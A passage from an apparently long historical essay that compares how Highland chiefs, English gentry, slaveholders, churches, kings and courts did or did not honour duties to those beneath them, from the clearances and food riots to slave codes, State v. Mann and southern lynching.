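In the Scottish Highlands, custom gave ordinary people a stronger claim on their superiors. A clan consisted of a chief, his real and supposed kin, and others who lived under his protection. Its members believed they had a hereditary right, called *dùthchas* in Gaelic, to live on the clan's land. Allan Macinnes's *Clanship, Commerce and the House of Stuart* (1996) contrasts this with *oighreachd*, the chief's title to the land under a royal charter. Scottish courts recognised only the chief's title, but this hardly mattered to his tenants as long as he also believed in *dùthchas*.

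Highland chiefs had a practical reason to believe in their customary duty to their clansmen. Before 1746 a chief's power depended on how many men he could raise to fight other clans or the government, so he wanted many families on his land even if they paid him little. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that Cameron of Lochiel never had more than £500 a year in rent, yet took 800 of his people into the Jacobite rising of 1745, an attempt to restore the exiled Stuart kings. Smith added that a sheep or half a crown had until recently been a common rent for land that supported a family.

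The men did not always follow willingly. After the rising, many prisoners said their chiefs had threatened to burn their houses if they stayed at home. The prisoners had a motive to say this, since the court could hang them, but other witnesses also described such threats.

The government defeated the Jacobite rising at Culloden in April 1746. Parliament then banned Highlanders from carrying arms and abolished both the chiefs' hereditary courts and the holding of land in return for military service. Chiefs could no longer use their followers as private armies. The English writer Samuel Johnson toured the region in 1773 and saw chiefs turning "from patriarchal rulers to rapacious landlords".

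The change began before the battle of Culloden in 1746. In 1737 the second Duke of Argyll, head of Clan Campbell, offered farms on Mull, Tiree and the nearby mainland to the highest bidder. Many chiefs already had houses in Edinburgh or London, and large debts. Landlords still needed people on their estates after 1746. They raised regiments for the British army and promised land to families who supplied a son. On the islands and the west coast they also needed workers to gather and burn seaweed for kelp, an ash used in making glass and soap. They divided farms into tiny holdings, called crofts, too small to support a family without kelp work. When tenants began emigrating in large numbers, landlords backed a law of 1803 that raised the price of the passage. The kelp price collapsed after the Napoleonic Wars, and within a generation many of the same estates were paying people to leave.

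### The Sutherland clearances

Lowland sheep farmers could pay far more than Highland tenants for the same inland hills, so landlords removed whole communities in what are known as the clearances. The largest took place in Sutherland between about 1807 and 1821. Estimates of the number of people moved range from several thousand to 15,000.

Elizabeth, Countess of Sutherland, had inherited the earldom as a baby, and her family had held it for centuries. Gaels regarded her as the head of her people. Her husband, the Marquess of Stafford, was one of the richest men in Britain. Their agents moved tenants from the inland valleys to small plots on the coast, where they were supposed to live by fishing, though few had done so before. Some tenants protested that their sons had earned their families the land by joining the countess's regiment.

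In 1814 Patrick Sellar, an agent of the estate, carried out evictions in Strathnaver, where he was about to take over part of the cleared land as a sheep farm. Neighbours carried Margaret Mackay, a bedridden woman said to be nearly a hundred, out of a house just before his men burned it. She died a few days later. In 1816 a jury made up largely of landowners and other prosperous men acquitted Sellar of culpable homicide.

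The Sutherland family seem to have believed that they were rescuing their tenants from poverty and periodic famine, and the famines were real. They could afford to leave the tenants where they were, so greed does not fully explain the removals. James Loch, who ran the Stafford estates, later claimed that the family took no rent out of the county between 1811 and 1833 and put more than £60,000 into it. He was defending his own work, but historians agree that the family spent heavily on roads, harbours and villages. The countess still believed that her rank obliged her to care for her people, but she and her advisers decided what that care meant and set aside the people's claim to the land.

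Many of those evicted still believed in that claim. Gaelic poets of the clearances often cursed the factors (estate managers) and the sheep but spared the chief. They may have been prudent, or may have found it hard to accept that a chief would do this knowingly.

### Chiefs in the famine of the 1840s

Potato blight destroyed the Highlanders' main food in 1846, and the famine showed how much of the chiefs' customary duty survived. Scottish law gave the able-bodied poor no right to relief, so landlords who fed them were under heavy pressure from government officials but had no legal obligation.

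Norman MacLeod of MacLeod, a hereditary chief on Skye, took his duty as chief seriously enough to buy meal for thousands of people when he was already in debt. The cost ruined him, and in 1849 he handed his estate over to trustees and went to London, where he became a government clerk.

Other old families evicted their tenants. Lord Macdonald, whose ancestors had been chiefs in Skye and North Uist for centuries, was also deep in debt. In 1849 his agents evicted some 600 people from Sollas in North Uist, while police protected the agents from women throwing stones. In 1853 Josephine Macdonell, widow of the chief of Glengarry, cleared about 400 people from Knoydart. Most sailed for Canada, and workmen pulled down the houses of those who stayed.

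New landowners varied just as much in how they treated their tenants. Colonel John Gordon of Cluny had bought Barra and South Uist from bankrupt chiefs. In 1851 he shipped about 1,700 tenants to Quebec, where they arrived destitute. Witnesses said that his men had hunted down and tied up some who refused to board. James Matheson, who had made his fortune selling opium in China, bought Lewis in 1844. He spent tens of thousands of pounds on food and public works there, then gave tenants who had fallen behind on their rent a choice between emigration and eviction.

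T. M. Devine's *The Great Highland Famine* (1988) credits landlords and charities with keeping deaths far below those in Ireland. Devine also shows that much of the western Highlands had been sold since 1800, mostly because the old families were bankrupt. These sales suggest another reason why the duty faded. A chief who kept too many tenants on low rents and fed them in bad years was more likely to lose his estate, and the buyer owed the clan nothing. Generosity was probably a minor cause of the sales, since chiefs lost far more money through expensive living. But its only effect on landholding was to make losses more likely, since no chief gained land by being generous.

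*Dùthchas* eventually entered the law. After rent strikes and land seizures in the 1880s, crofters told a royal commission that they had an ancestral right to their land. In 1886 Parliament gave them secure tenure, fair rents and the right to leave their crofts to their heirs. By then many families with such claims lived in Canada, Australia or Glasgow.

### Bread and the English crowd

English country gentlemen also claimed to look after the poor. They gave dinners at Christmas and sold grain cheaply in bad winters. As magistrates, they could order a parish to support a hungry family. Under laws of 1598 and 1601, each parish taxed occupiers of property to relieve its poor. In 1803 about a million people, more than one in ten, received some relief, at a cost of over £4 million.

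The poor law's great advantage was that it did not depend on anyone's sense of honour. It also limited what any one landlord had to give, because the whole parish shared the bill. Some landlords avoided even their share by pulling down cottages, so that labourers had to live, and claim relief, in the next parish. The economist George Boyer argued in 1990 that farmers in the grain-growing south, who dominated parish meetings, used relief to keep workers nearby through the winter. Ratepayers who hired no labourers paid part of the cost.

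Food riots are the best-known case of poor people holding the gentry to their professed duties. In *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century* (1971), the historian E. P. Thompson found that rioters were often disciplined and believed they were defending a right, whereas other historians had treated the riots as outbursts of hunger. By "moral economy" Thompson meant a shared view of how farmers, millers and bakers ought to behave when food was short. They should sell grain openly in the local market, let the poor buy before the dealers, and not send it elsewhere for a better price.

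Tudor and Stuart governments had issued these rules, and in shortages had told magistrates to search barns for hoarded grain. By the eighteenth century magistrates seldom applied the rules, and Parliament repealed some of the main statutes in 1772. Crowds then enforced the rules themselves. At Honiton in Devon in 1766, lace-workers took corn from farmers, sold it in the market at a price they thought fair, then gave the farmers the money and returned their sacks.

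This resembles the bargain Genovese described between American slaves and their masters, but English labourers could enforce it much more easily. Nobody could sell them, and most magistrates had few soldiers at hand. A magistrate could side with them at little expense to himself, since the farmer or miller took the loss. Many gentlemen disliked grain dealers anyway. But high grain prices allowed landowners to charge higher rents, and the courts hanged some rioters. Thompson thought much of the gentry's paternalism was theatre, occasional gestures that earned a lot of gratitude for the money.

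In *Riots and Community Politics* (1983), John Bohstedt emphasized bargaining over shared beliefs. He studied more than 600 riots between 1790 and 1810. In small Devon towns, crowds and magistrates knew each other, and a riot often led to cheaper bread without much violence. Riots were rougher and achieved less in Manchester, which had grown too fast for such ties to form. The two explanations are compatible, since people bargain better when the other side already accepts that their complaint has merit. But people had to riot because the gentry had not kept their word.

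### Tocqueville on lords and manufacturers

Tocqueville thought that the new industrial rich lacked even this much sense of obligation. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he asked whether manufacturing might create a new aristocracy. A man who spends twenty years making heads for pins, he wrote, becomes better at his task and less capable of anything else, while his employer learns to oversee a whole business. They become as unlike as lord and peasant, but have no lasting tie. The worker depends on employers in general rather than on a particular one. The two meet at the factory and don't know each other elsewhere, and the worker owes only his work and the employer only wages.

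A landed aristocracy was bound by law, or believed itself bound by custom, to help its people in distress, whereas the manufacturer "first impoverishes and debases the men who serve it, and then abandons them" to public charity. Defenders of serfdom liked such comparisons. Bartlett quotes Count Buturlin, who in 1803 found "something paternal and gentle" between a master and his born servant, but only money between an employer and a hired one. Bartlett answers that serfdom ultimately rested on coercion, whatever affection developed within it. He also tells of a gifted young servant in St Petersburg in the 1760s who, when a German scholar urged him to work hard and rise in the world, replied only that he was a serf.

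In Russia, lords had the legal duty to relieve their serfs that Tocqueville described, but they largely made the serfs pay for the relief. Highland chiefs fit his description while they needed soldiers. Afterwards, several of the oldest families in Scotland abandoned their people as he accused manufacturers of doing, leaving them to charity or putting them on ships. England's landed class mostly relied on a public tax for poor relief, the same arrangement to which he said manufacturers abandoned their workers.

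His claim about lasting ties has better support, both from Bohstedt's comparison of Devon with Manchester and from the good record of Russian lords who kept dues fixed for years. Yet some manufacturers also took on obligations when they had trouble finding workers. In 1791 a storm forced a ship full of emigrants from Skye into Greenock, on the Clyde. David Dale, who was building up a cotton mill at New Lanark, offered them jobs and houses, and a number of them stayed.

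## Church and state as limits on masters

England's poor law fed people whether or not their landlord cared about his honour, because parish officers could make him pay. Few slaves could turn to such an officer. But many had masters whose religion taught that God would judge how they treated the people they owned, which ought to have worried even a man certain of his rank. Whether he followed this teaching seems to have depended largely on the consequences he faced for ignoring it.

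### Baptism without freedom

In the late 1640s an enslaved man in Barbados told Richard Ligon, an English traveller, that he wanted to become a Christian. Ligon asked the man's master, who refused. According to Katharine Gerbner's *Christian Slavery* (2018), the planter believed that under English law he could not keep a Christian as a slave. He thought that if he let slaves convert, he would lose control of them and every planter on the island would curse him.

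English law was unclear about this. Gerbner traces the planter's belief to the Middle Ages, when Christians in western Europe gradually came to agree that they should not enslave one another. Because this norm protected only Christians, it gave masters a reason to keep their slaves from converting. Already in 1206, Pope Innocent III blamed owners' reluctance to let slaves convert on fear of losing money.

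Protestant missionaries won planters over largely by giving up the norm that Christians should not be held as slaves. According to The Gospel Coalition's review of Gerbner's *Christian Slavery*, they argued that conversion made a slave his master's equal before God but did not change his position on earth, and many of them promoted laws stating that conversion did not free slaves. Virginia had passed such a law in 1667. Barbados, meanwhile, began to exclude people by race rather than religion, and barred nonwhites from owning land.

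One of these missionaries, Elias Neau, was a French Protestant who had spent several years as a prisoner in Louis XIV's galleys and dungeons because of his religion. In 1704 he opened a school for slaves in New York, and he lobbied for the colony's 1706 law declaring that baptism did not free anyone. His imprisonment had evidently made him want to teach slaves, but it had not turned him against slavery. The law won him little trust among colonists, who blamed his school after slaves revolted in 1712. AAIHS's *From Protestant Supremacy to Christian Slavery* reports that the assembly then moved to restrict slaves' literacy. Even before the revolt, Neau had worried that his pupils came only for the books.

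Neau worked for the Society for the Propagation of the Gospel, an Anglican missionary body that became a slaveholder in 1710, when it inherited two sugar plantations in Barbados. For some years its managers branded new slaves on the chest with the word "Society". For most of the century more people died on the estates than were born there. The bishops and clergymen who ran the society from London treated their slaves much as other absentee owners did.

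### Churches that could punish

By the 1830s southern planters no longer feared that baptism would free slaves, and many let preachers onto their land. These preachers also told masters their duties. Porter describes a code, based on the Old Testament household of Abraham, that condemned overworking slaves, sexually exploiting them and abandoning the old and sick. It required masters to provide decent food and clothing, rest on Sundays and regular preaching. Slavery's defenders taught such duties too, and the subtitle of William A. Smith's *Lectures on the Philosophy and Practice of Slavery* includes "the Duties of Masters to Slaves".

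A preacher could not reach a planter's slaves without the planter's permission, so he had good reason to stress how useful he would be. The Baptist theologian Basil Manly Jr. called religious instruction the "cheapest & most effective support of law & order". Needing the planter's permission also made it hard for preachers to report what they saw in the slave quarters.

Southern churches enforced their teaching by regularly trying members for drunkenness, adultery and dishonest dealing, and they expelled some of them. Porter found only one master tried for abusing a slave. A Presbyterian church in Tennessee gave him an elaborate public hearing and acquitted him. Churches could therefore have tried masters for abuse, but they almost never chose to. Slaveholders often led the congregation and paid the minister.

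The Quakers did use expulsion. From the 1750s the preacher John Woolman urged them to free their slaves, and Macmillan's *The Revolution and Slavery, 1776–1800* notes that many did. In 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, which governed Quakers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business. It also sent Woolman and others to visit slaveholders at home, often repeatedly. In the autumn of 1776 it told local meetings to disown anyone who still refused to free their slaves. A disowned Quaker could still attend worship, but he lost his say in the meeting and his standing among the people his family mostly traded with and married.

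The Quakers may have given up less by this than it seems. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that their resolution to free all their slaves showed they could not have many. Pack and Dimand point out that he relied on a false report, and his book appeared some months before the meeting acted. But he may have been right about the numbers. In *Quakers and Slavery* (1985), the historian Jean Soderlund found that most leaders of the yearly meeting had owned slaves at the start of the century, but only about a tenth did after the mid-1750s, so few of the people who made the rule strict stood to lose by it.

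Freeing slaves still required sacrifices from the remaining slaveholders, and in the South the state opposed it. North Carolina let owners free slaves only for "meritorious services", with a court's approval. When Quakers there freed people anyway in the 1770s, officials seized dozens of those freed and auctioned them. From 1808 the North Carolina Quaker meeting took legal ownership of its members' slaves and let them live more or less as free people. It eventually held hundreds.

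### Virginia from 1782 to 1806

Before the American Revolution, a Virginian who wanted to free a slave needed the approval of the governor and his council. Our American Revolution's *The Business of Freeing a Slave in Virginia* counts fewer than 25 people who gained their freedom this way after 1723. In 1782, partly because Quakers had pressed for it, the legislature let owners free slaves by deed or will. According to Colonial Williamsburg, an owner who freed children, the sick or anyone over 45 had to go on supporting them, so he could not use the law to get rid of people who could no longer work.

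The historian Eva Sheppard Wolf estimated that about 10,000 people gained their freedom before the legislature restricted manumission again in 1806, while *The Virginia Manumission Act, 1782*, a textbook chapter, puts the total at about 20,000. Virginia had almost 300,000 slaves in 1790. Owners therefore freed between 3 and 7 per cent of that number in 24 years, and the slave population still grew to about 400,000 by 1810.

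Some owners acted on principle. In a 1787 deed reproduced in Free African Americans' *Virginia Slaves Freed in Virginia after 1782*, George Corbin wrote that it was "Repugnant to Christianity and even common Honesty" to live in ease as a slaveholder. Wolf sampled deeds from eight counties to see how common this was. According to Legal History Blog's *Gellman reviews Wolf, Race and Liberty* (2007), she concluded that most owners acted on principle only in the first decade. From the mid-1790s they mainly freed selected individuals, to reward or secure loyalty. Promising one man freedom could make several others work harder, so this kind of manumission suited owners who meant to keep slavery.

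The churches' resolve against slavery weakened at about the same time. In 1784 the Methodists ordered members to draw up plans for freeing their slaves, but suspended the rule within months because of opposition. Virginia's Baptists condemned slavery in 1790 but decided three years later that it was a question for the legislature. Both churches were growing fast among people who owned slaves or hoped to, and a rule like the Quakers' would have driven many of them away.

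Robert Carter III acted on his beliefs without a church forcing him to. He was a grandson of one of the richest men in colonial Virginia and became a Baptist in 1778. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Robert Carter and Manumission* reports that he paid slaves who volunteered to work on Sundays, believed slaves who accused overseers, and eventually forbade whipping. In 1791 he took a "Deed of Gift" to the county courthouse. It declared slavery "contrary to the true principles of Religion & justice" and set a timetable for freeing his slaves, fifteen a year at first. Christ Church's *Robert Carter III's 1791 Deed of Gift* counts 452 people covered by the deed. The Nomini Hall Slave Legacy Project, run by their descendants, has counted 511 names.

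Carter freed more people than any other American slaveholder before the Civil War, and gave up much of his fortune to do it. His neighbours opposed him, and in 1793 he moved to Baltimore. By the time he died in 1804, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *Robert Carter III* (2025), most of his family disliked him and Virginia's gentry held him in contempt. The gentry thus used esteem to enforce a norm against freeing slaves.

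Carter's beliefs had persuaded him to free the people he enslaved, but he does not seem to have trusted his heirs to share them. He planned to free people over many years, and a promise alone would have given little protection to those his children inherited. He therefore recorded the deed in court and put a Baptist preacher, Benjamin Dawson, in charge of carrying it out. Some of the heirs sued, leaving the freedom of the younger people on his list dependent on the courts. Virginia's highest court upheld the deed in 1808.

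### Manumission under Islamic law

Islam encouraged manumission more explicitly than Christianity did. The Quran describes freeing a slave as a good deed and prescribes it as penance for some offences, such as breaking an oath or killing a believer by accident. It also tells masters to let slaves buy their freedom under a contract if they ask to and the master sees good in them, though most jurists treated this as a recommendation. Sayings attributed to Muhammad call slaves their masters' brothers and tell masters to feed and clothe them as they do themselves.

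Some of the protections were legally binding. A master could not sell a slave woman who had borne him a child. She became free when he died, and the child was free from birth, whereas in Virginia the child would have been a slave. In the school of law that Ottoman judges followed, these protections generally applied only if the master acknowledged the child as his. Slaves could also take a master to court for breaking a contract to free them. Ottoman court registers record some who won, usually with witnesses or a document.

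The registers show that masters freed slaves, often when it suited them. The historian Halil Sahillioğlu studied registers from around 1500 in Bursa, a centre of the silk trade, where owners promised weavers their freedom in return for a set quantity of cloth. A skilled weaver could easily spoil expensive silk, so his owner gained from giving him a reason to take care. By the nineteenth century, Ottoman custom favoured freeing household slaves after about seven to ten years.

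We don't know what share of slaves in Muslim countries gained their freedom, because registers of manumissions leave out those who died as slaves. Custom probably did least for people far from the master's household, such as plantation workers. Frequent manumission also sustained the slave trade, because a family that freed its servants after ten years had to buy new ones, and traders went on bringing captives from Africa and the Caucasus. Islamic teaching probably shortened many people's slavery but reduced the risk of capture only for free Muslims, whom it was illegal to enslave.

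### Adam Smith on masters who make the laws

Adam Smith did not expect religion to protect slaves, because the masters in Britain's colonies, he told his students, were Christians. He thought who governed mattered more. In a lecture quoted in Weinstein (2019), he said that lawmakers who owned slaves would "never make any laws mitigating their usage" and would only strengthen their own authority as masters.

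In Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith argued that magistrates could protect slaves more easily under an arbitrary government than in a free colony. A magistrate who protects a slave interferes with the master's property. In a free colony the master sits in the assembly or votes for someone who does, so the magistrate hardly dares to act. Under an arbitrary government, magistrates interfere with everybody's property anyway, and can have a man locked up for managing it in a way they dislike. They can protect a slave at little risk, and Smith thought ordinary humanity would incline them to. He also thought a master would have more respect for a slave whom the magistrate protected and would treat him more gently, making the slave more loyal and more useful.

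Kings also had a selfish reason to help. Pack and Dimand report that, in Smith's lectures, a king gains from anything that weakens his nobles, and he can judge between master and slave more impartially because he is neither. Smith considered freedom and wealth the greatest blessings people could have, but he thought both made slavery harsher. He therefore concluded that a humane man would wish for neither in a country where most people were slaves. He did not think a king would abolish slavery, because the nobles would rebel.

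Smith's example from Rome is weaker than he made it sound. Vedius Pollio, a rich friend of Augustus, ordered a slave thrown to the fish in his pond for a slight fault, and Smith writes that the emperor angrily made him free all his slaves. In Seneca's older version, the boy had broken a crystal cup and threw himself at Augustus's feet while the emperor was dining there. Augustus had him released and the rest of the crystal smashed. The boy was saved because the emperor happened to be a guest that evening, and a slave whose master was entertaining someone else would have had nobody to appeal to.

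Russia is harder to reconcile with Smith's argument. Few rulers in Europe had more arbitrary power than the tsars, yet officials rarely enforced Paul I's limit on labour dues. Most of those officials were nobles or had to work with them. A ruler's power helps subordinates only if the local officials who use it are independent of the masters.

### The Code Noir

Smith believed that French planters managed their slaves better than English planters did, and he credited the French government. Louis XIV had issued a slave code for the French Caribbean in 1685, later known as the Code Noir. Masters had to baptise their slaves as Catholics, give them Sundays off, supply a fixed weekly ration of flour and salt meat or fish, and keep them when they were old or sick. They could chain and whip slaves but not torture or mutilate them, and could not sell husbands, wives and young children separately if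 they owned the whole family. The code also let courts cut off a runaway's ears, and it prescribed death for a slave who hit his master in the face, or who hit him elsewhere and left a bruise or drew blood.

A slave whose master starved or abused him could complain to the king's attorney, who was supposed to prosecute at no cost to the slave. But another article barred slaves' testimony from counting as proof, and on most plantations the only other witnesses were the master, his family and his employees.

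In 1788 fourteen slaves in Saint-Domingue went to the authorities in Le Cap and reported that their master, a coffee planter named Nicolas Le Jeune, had killed several people he suspected of poisoning and was torturing two women. Investigators found the women in chains with badly burned legs, and both soon died. Le Jeune's neighbours petitioned on his behalf, and white witnesses defended him. The governor and the intendant, the king's two chief officials there, wanted a conviction but reported to Paris that the colony's safety seemed to depend on his acquittal, and the courts acquitted him.

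Malick Ghachem, who examines the case in *The Old Regime and the Haitian Revolution* (2012), argues that royal officials opposed torture largely because they feared it would provoke a revolt. Like the magistrates Smith had in mind, these officials were outsiders with broad powers and a reason to use them, but the planters still prevailed. Four years earlier, colonists had also resisted new royal rules that limited whipping and working hours and required plantation managers to keep records. Courts very rarely convicted masters of cruelty at any point in the code's history.

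Death rates among slaves were also high in the French islands. French and other traders landed roughly three-quarters of a million Africans in Saint-Domingue, which had about half a million slaves when they revolted in 1791. That ratio of slaves to arrivals was little better than in Jamaica, where an elected assembly of planters made the laws. The Code Noir may still have restrained some masters, but the death rates provide no evidence of it.

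### Tannenbaum and his critics

In Spanish America, slaves had a better chance of winning something in court. *Las Siete Partidas*, the thirteenth-century law code of Alfonso X of Castile, set limits on masters and gave slaves several routes to freedom. A slave could complain to a judge of cruelty or starvation, and the judge could order the slave sold to another master. Gerbner adds that the Spanish and Portuguese kings promoted the baptism of slaves partly to check the power of their colonists, the motive Smith attributed to kings.

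Frank Tannenbaum, a historian at Columbia University, made this law the centre of *Slave and Citizen* (1946). He argued that Spanish and Portuguese law, together with the Catholic Church, treated a slave as a person who had a soul and had fallen into misfortune. In his account, masters therefore often freed slaves, and free Black people found a place in society. English colonists had no slave law to bring with them, and made one that treated slaves as property.

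Manumission figures support him. Free people made up about 39 per cent of Cuba's population of African descent in 1792, compared with about 6 per cent in the American South in 1860.

Cuban slaves could also buy themselves in instalments, a practice called *coartación*. If an appraiser valued a man at 400 pesos and he paid 100, he owed 300 more, and his owner could not raise the price even if slave prices rose. A town council official, the *síndico*, was supposed to represent slaves in disputes over prices and mistreatment, but *síndicos* came from the local elite and often owned slaves. Most of the slaves who managed to use these rights lived in towns, where they could earn money and find the *síndico*'s office.

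Critics answered that Tannenbaum had confused the law with what masters did. According to a 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books, the historian Charles Boxer had found plenty of harsh treatment in the Portuguese empire, along with reluctance to let slaves be baptised, and few priests in Brazil pressed for abolition. Genovese thought that slavery was harsher the more closely a colony was tied to the world market, whatever its religion. Cuba fits his argument well. It turned to sugar on a large scale in the 1790s, and by 1841 free people's share of the population of African descent had fallen to 26 per cent, mainly because planters were importing so many slaves.

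The Spanish crown also retreated when planters objected. In 1789 it issued a code for the whole empire that capped whippings at 25 lashes and required priests and officials to inspect estates. Planters in Havana, Caracas and New Orleans protested, and by 1794 the crown had shelved the code.

The historian Alejandro de la Fuente revived part of Tannenbaum's argument in *Slave Law and Claims-Making in Cuba* (2004). He agrees with Tannenbaum's critics that the old codes gave slaves nothing automatically. But slaves used the codes to make claims, and won often enough to turn customs such as *coartación* into rights that judges enforced. Without a court willing to hear them, they could only have asked their masters for favours. Cuba's slave regulations of 1842 included *coartación* and obliged owners to accept a first payment of 50 pesos or more towards a slave's freedom.

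Few of the island's slaves benefited from these rights. The slave register of 1871 lists some 288,000 people, of whom about 2,100 had begun to buy their freedom. That figure leaves out everyone who had already finished paying, so it understates the custom's effect, but few cane cutters could ever have saved the price.

Tannenbaum and his critics were partly measuring different things. A slave in Havana had a much better chance of dying free than one in Alabama, who had a better chance of living to old age and seeing their children grow up, unless they were sold. Traders landed more than 750,000 Africans in Cuba, but in 1862 it had only about 590,000 people of African descent, slave and free. The slave population of the United States, by contrast, was growing without imports. Spanish law helped people get out of slavery but seems to have done very little for those in the sugar fields.

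### Protectors of slaves

British policy in the 1820s was something close to a test of Smith's argument. The government wanted amelioration, meaning better treatment of slaves without freeing them. Jamaica, Barbados and the other old colonies had elected assemblies of planters, which London could only urge to act. London ruled Trinidad and the colonies that became British Guiana more or less directly, so it could give orders there.

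An 1824 order for Trinidad banned the flogging of women and forbade drivers to carry whips in the fields. Owners had to wait a day before whipping a man and keep a record of the punishment. Slaves could buy their freedom at an appraised price even if the owner objected. The order also created a Protector of Slaves, a paid official who heard complaints and went to court on slaves' behalf. The other directly ruled colonies got similar rules over the next few years. Jamaica's assembly refused an independent protector. The island already had "councils of protection", made up of the magistrates and vestrymen of each parish, who were mostly planters. Smith was right to this extent, because reforms of this kind went much further where masters did not make the laws.

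The protectors were less independent than their title suggested. Trinidad's first, Henry Gloster, owned slaves, and London did not completely ban protectors from doing so until 1830. Randy Browne's *Surviving Slavery in the British Caribbean* (2017) uses the unusually full records of Berbice, in Guiana, where slaves had long been able to complain to an official called the fiscal. They complained of floggings, short rations, overwork and lost free time. Officials fined some owners and managers, but they dismissed many of the complaints and had some of the slaves whipped for making them. Slaves kept coming, often after a long walk and without permission, so they must have thought the chance of success was worth the risk of a whipping. We cannot judge how well the office protected slaves in general by counting how many won, because those with the most violent masters may not have dared to go.

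Reform from above could also set off a revolt. In 1823 slaves in Demerara heard that London had ordered something in their favour and believed their masters were hiding it, as Russian peasants would believe of their landlords in 1861. The governor had received instructions against flogging women but had not yet made them public. Thousands rose that August. They killed only two or three white people, while soldiers and courts killed some 200 or more slaves. Colonists blamed the missionary John Smith, whose chapel several of the leaders attended. A court martial sentenced him to death, and he died in jail.

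Slave numbers still fell in Trinidad and Demerara while they grew in self-governing Barbados. The shortage of women in the newer colonies explains part of the difference, but the gap also suggests that a distant ruler could limit flogging more easily than overwork, because inspectors could check punishment books but could not watch every cane field at harvest.

### State v. Mann

In North Carolina, John Mann hired an enslaved woman named Lydia from her owner, Elizabeth Jones. Murray writes in *State v. Mann* that he was whipping her for a trifling offence when she tried to run, and he shot and badly wounded her. A jury convicted him of assault, but the state supreme court overturned the conviction in 1829. Judge Thomas Ruffin held that no one could prosecute a master or hirer for assaulting a slave unless a statute allowed it.

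Lydia could not have complained to anyone. North Carolina did not allow slaves to testify against whites, so a case like hers depended on white witnesses and a willing prosecutor. Jones could still sue Mann if he had lowered Lydia's value.

Lawyers for the state had compared a master to a parent or a teacher, whose power over a child has limits. Ruffin replied that parents and teachers have power for the child's good, whereas the purpose of slavery is "the profit of the master, his security and the public safety". He argued that nobody could persuade a slave that he had a moral duty to work for someone else's benefit, so only complete power over his body would make him obey. If courts began to judge which punishments were fair, he warned, slaves would learn that they could appeal against their masters. Ruffin wrote that every person must privately reject the master's complete power as a moral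 principle, but that it was the law, and he thought a judge had to set his own belief aside.

He was also one of the masters Smith described as making the laws. He owned slaves, and the legal scholar Eric Muller has shown that he was a partner in a slave-trading business in the 1820s.

Ruffin reassured his readers that slaves had other protection: a few statutes, the owner's private interest, the affection of people who had grown up together, and the "frowns and deep execrations of the community" against cruel masters. Private interest could not have protected Lydia very well, because Mann had only hired her. He may never have met her before. The community had condemned Mann through a jury's guilty verdict, which Ruffin had just overturned. The verdict is good evidence that some white southerners did resent a wrong done to a slave, as Adam Smith thought a bystander would, but the jurors needed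 the court's support to act on that resentment.

Legal History Blog's *Greene on New Evidence on Old Case* (2009) notes that the opinion gained more traction among abolitionists than in the South. Harriet Beecher Stowe, who wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, admired its honesty, according to NCpedia's *State v. John Mann*. Slaveholders who publicly compared themselves to fathers probably did not welcome the opinion, because the judge had rejected that comparison.

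North Carolina's courts protected slaves' lives. In *State v. Reed* (1823), one judge wrote that anyone who had felt "the mild precepts of Christianity" would abhor giving a master power over a slave's life, and he challenged the defence to produce any law that gave masters this power. In 1839 Ruffin upheld a death sentence against John Hoover, who had tortured an enslaved woman named Mira over several months until she died, and the state hanged him. If Mira had survived, Ruffin's earlier ruling would probably have protected Hoover from any charge.

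## Secure and threatened elites compared

Whether secure or threatened elites treated their subordinates worse depends on which harms we count. Judge Ruffin defended masters' power at a time when hardly anyone in North Carolina could challenge it. Forty years later, former slaves were voting and sitting in the state's legislature, and white men were whipping and murdering some of them for it. This contrast suggests that an elite is most dangerous when it fears for its rank, but Bennet Barrow had whipped most of his field workers while his own rank was secure.

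A threatened elite here means one whose members have reason to think that they or their heirs could lose their rank. The definition does not cover fear of revolt, such as the Spartans' fear of their helots.

### Fixed and contested ranks

In *South Africa* (1967), the sociologist Pierre van den Berghe argued that the country's whites were trying to keep a master-servant model of race relations that had worked in the isolated farming society of the nineteenth century but was incompatible with modern industry. In *Race and Racism*, published the same year, he distinguished more generally between two types of race relations.

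He called the first type paternalistic. Everyone knows his rank, and hardly anyone contests it. The dominant group regards its subordinates as childish and lazy, but likeable as long as they behave. Strict etiquette marks the difference in rank, so master and servant can live in the same house. His main examples were the plantations of Brazil and the American South. In the second type, which he called competitive, the groups compete for jobs, homes and votes. The dominant group sees its subordinates as insolent and dangerous, and relies on segregation because etiquette no longer keeps them subordinate. He thought that racial violence in paternalistic systems came mostly from revolts by subordinates, while in competitive systems the dominant group also rioted and lynched.

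Tocqueville thought that people talked easily across ranks fixed by birth, but that the English were on guard with one another because money had blurred their ranks and they were as proud of rank as ever. Two Englishmen who met on the far side of the world would avoid each other, he wrote, in case some small favour drew one of them into an unsuitable acquaintance. He had already applied the same idea to race in the first volume of *Democracy in America* (1835), claiming that prejudice against Black people was stronger in the states that had abolished slavery than in those that kept it. In his account, a southern master could let a slave come close because he could put him back in his place at any moment, whereas white northerners kept their distance from Black people for fear that the two might one day be confused.

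Tocqueville was describing avoidance, which is different from cruelty. A northerner who refused to sit beside a Black passenger did far less harm than a master who sold an enslaved man's children.

Van den Berghe's distinction does concern violence, but it combines several changes. When slavery ended, white southerners lost both their secure rank and their ownership of the people below them. If a mob killed a slave before the war, the owner lost property worth hundreds of dollars and could sue. After 1865 nobody owned the victim, so lynching might have increased even if whites had felt as secure as ever. The connection with industry is also doubtful, because most lynchings took place in the countryside and small towns.

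### Lynching and its causes

In *A Festival of Violence* (1995), the sociologists Stewart Tolnay and E. M. Beck counted 2,805 people killed by mobs in ten southern states between 1882 and 1930, nearly 2,500 of them Black. Researchers have mainly tested two explanations, that whites were defending their livelihoods and that they were defending their control of elections.

A case from Memphis fits the first explanation. In 1892 a mob killed Thomas Moss and two other men from the People's Grocery, a Black-owned shop that had taken customers from a white grocer. A few days earlier, men at the shop had shot and wounded several deputies. The journalist Ida B. Wells, a friend of Moss, concluded that lynching was often used to get rid of Black people who were acquiring property.

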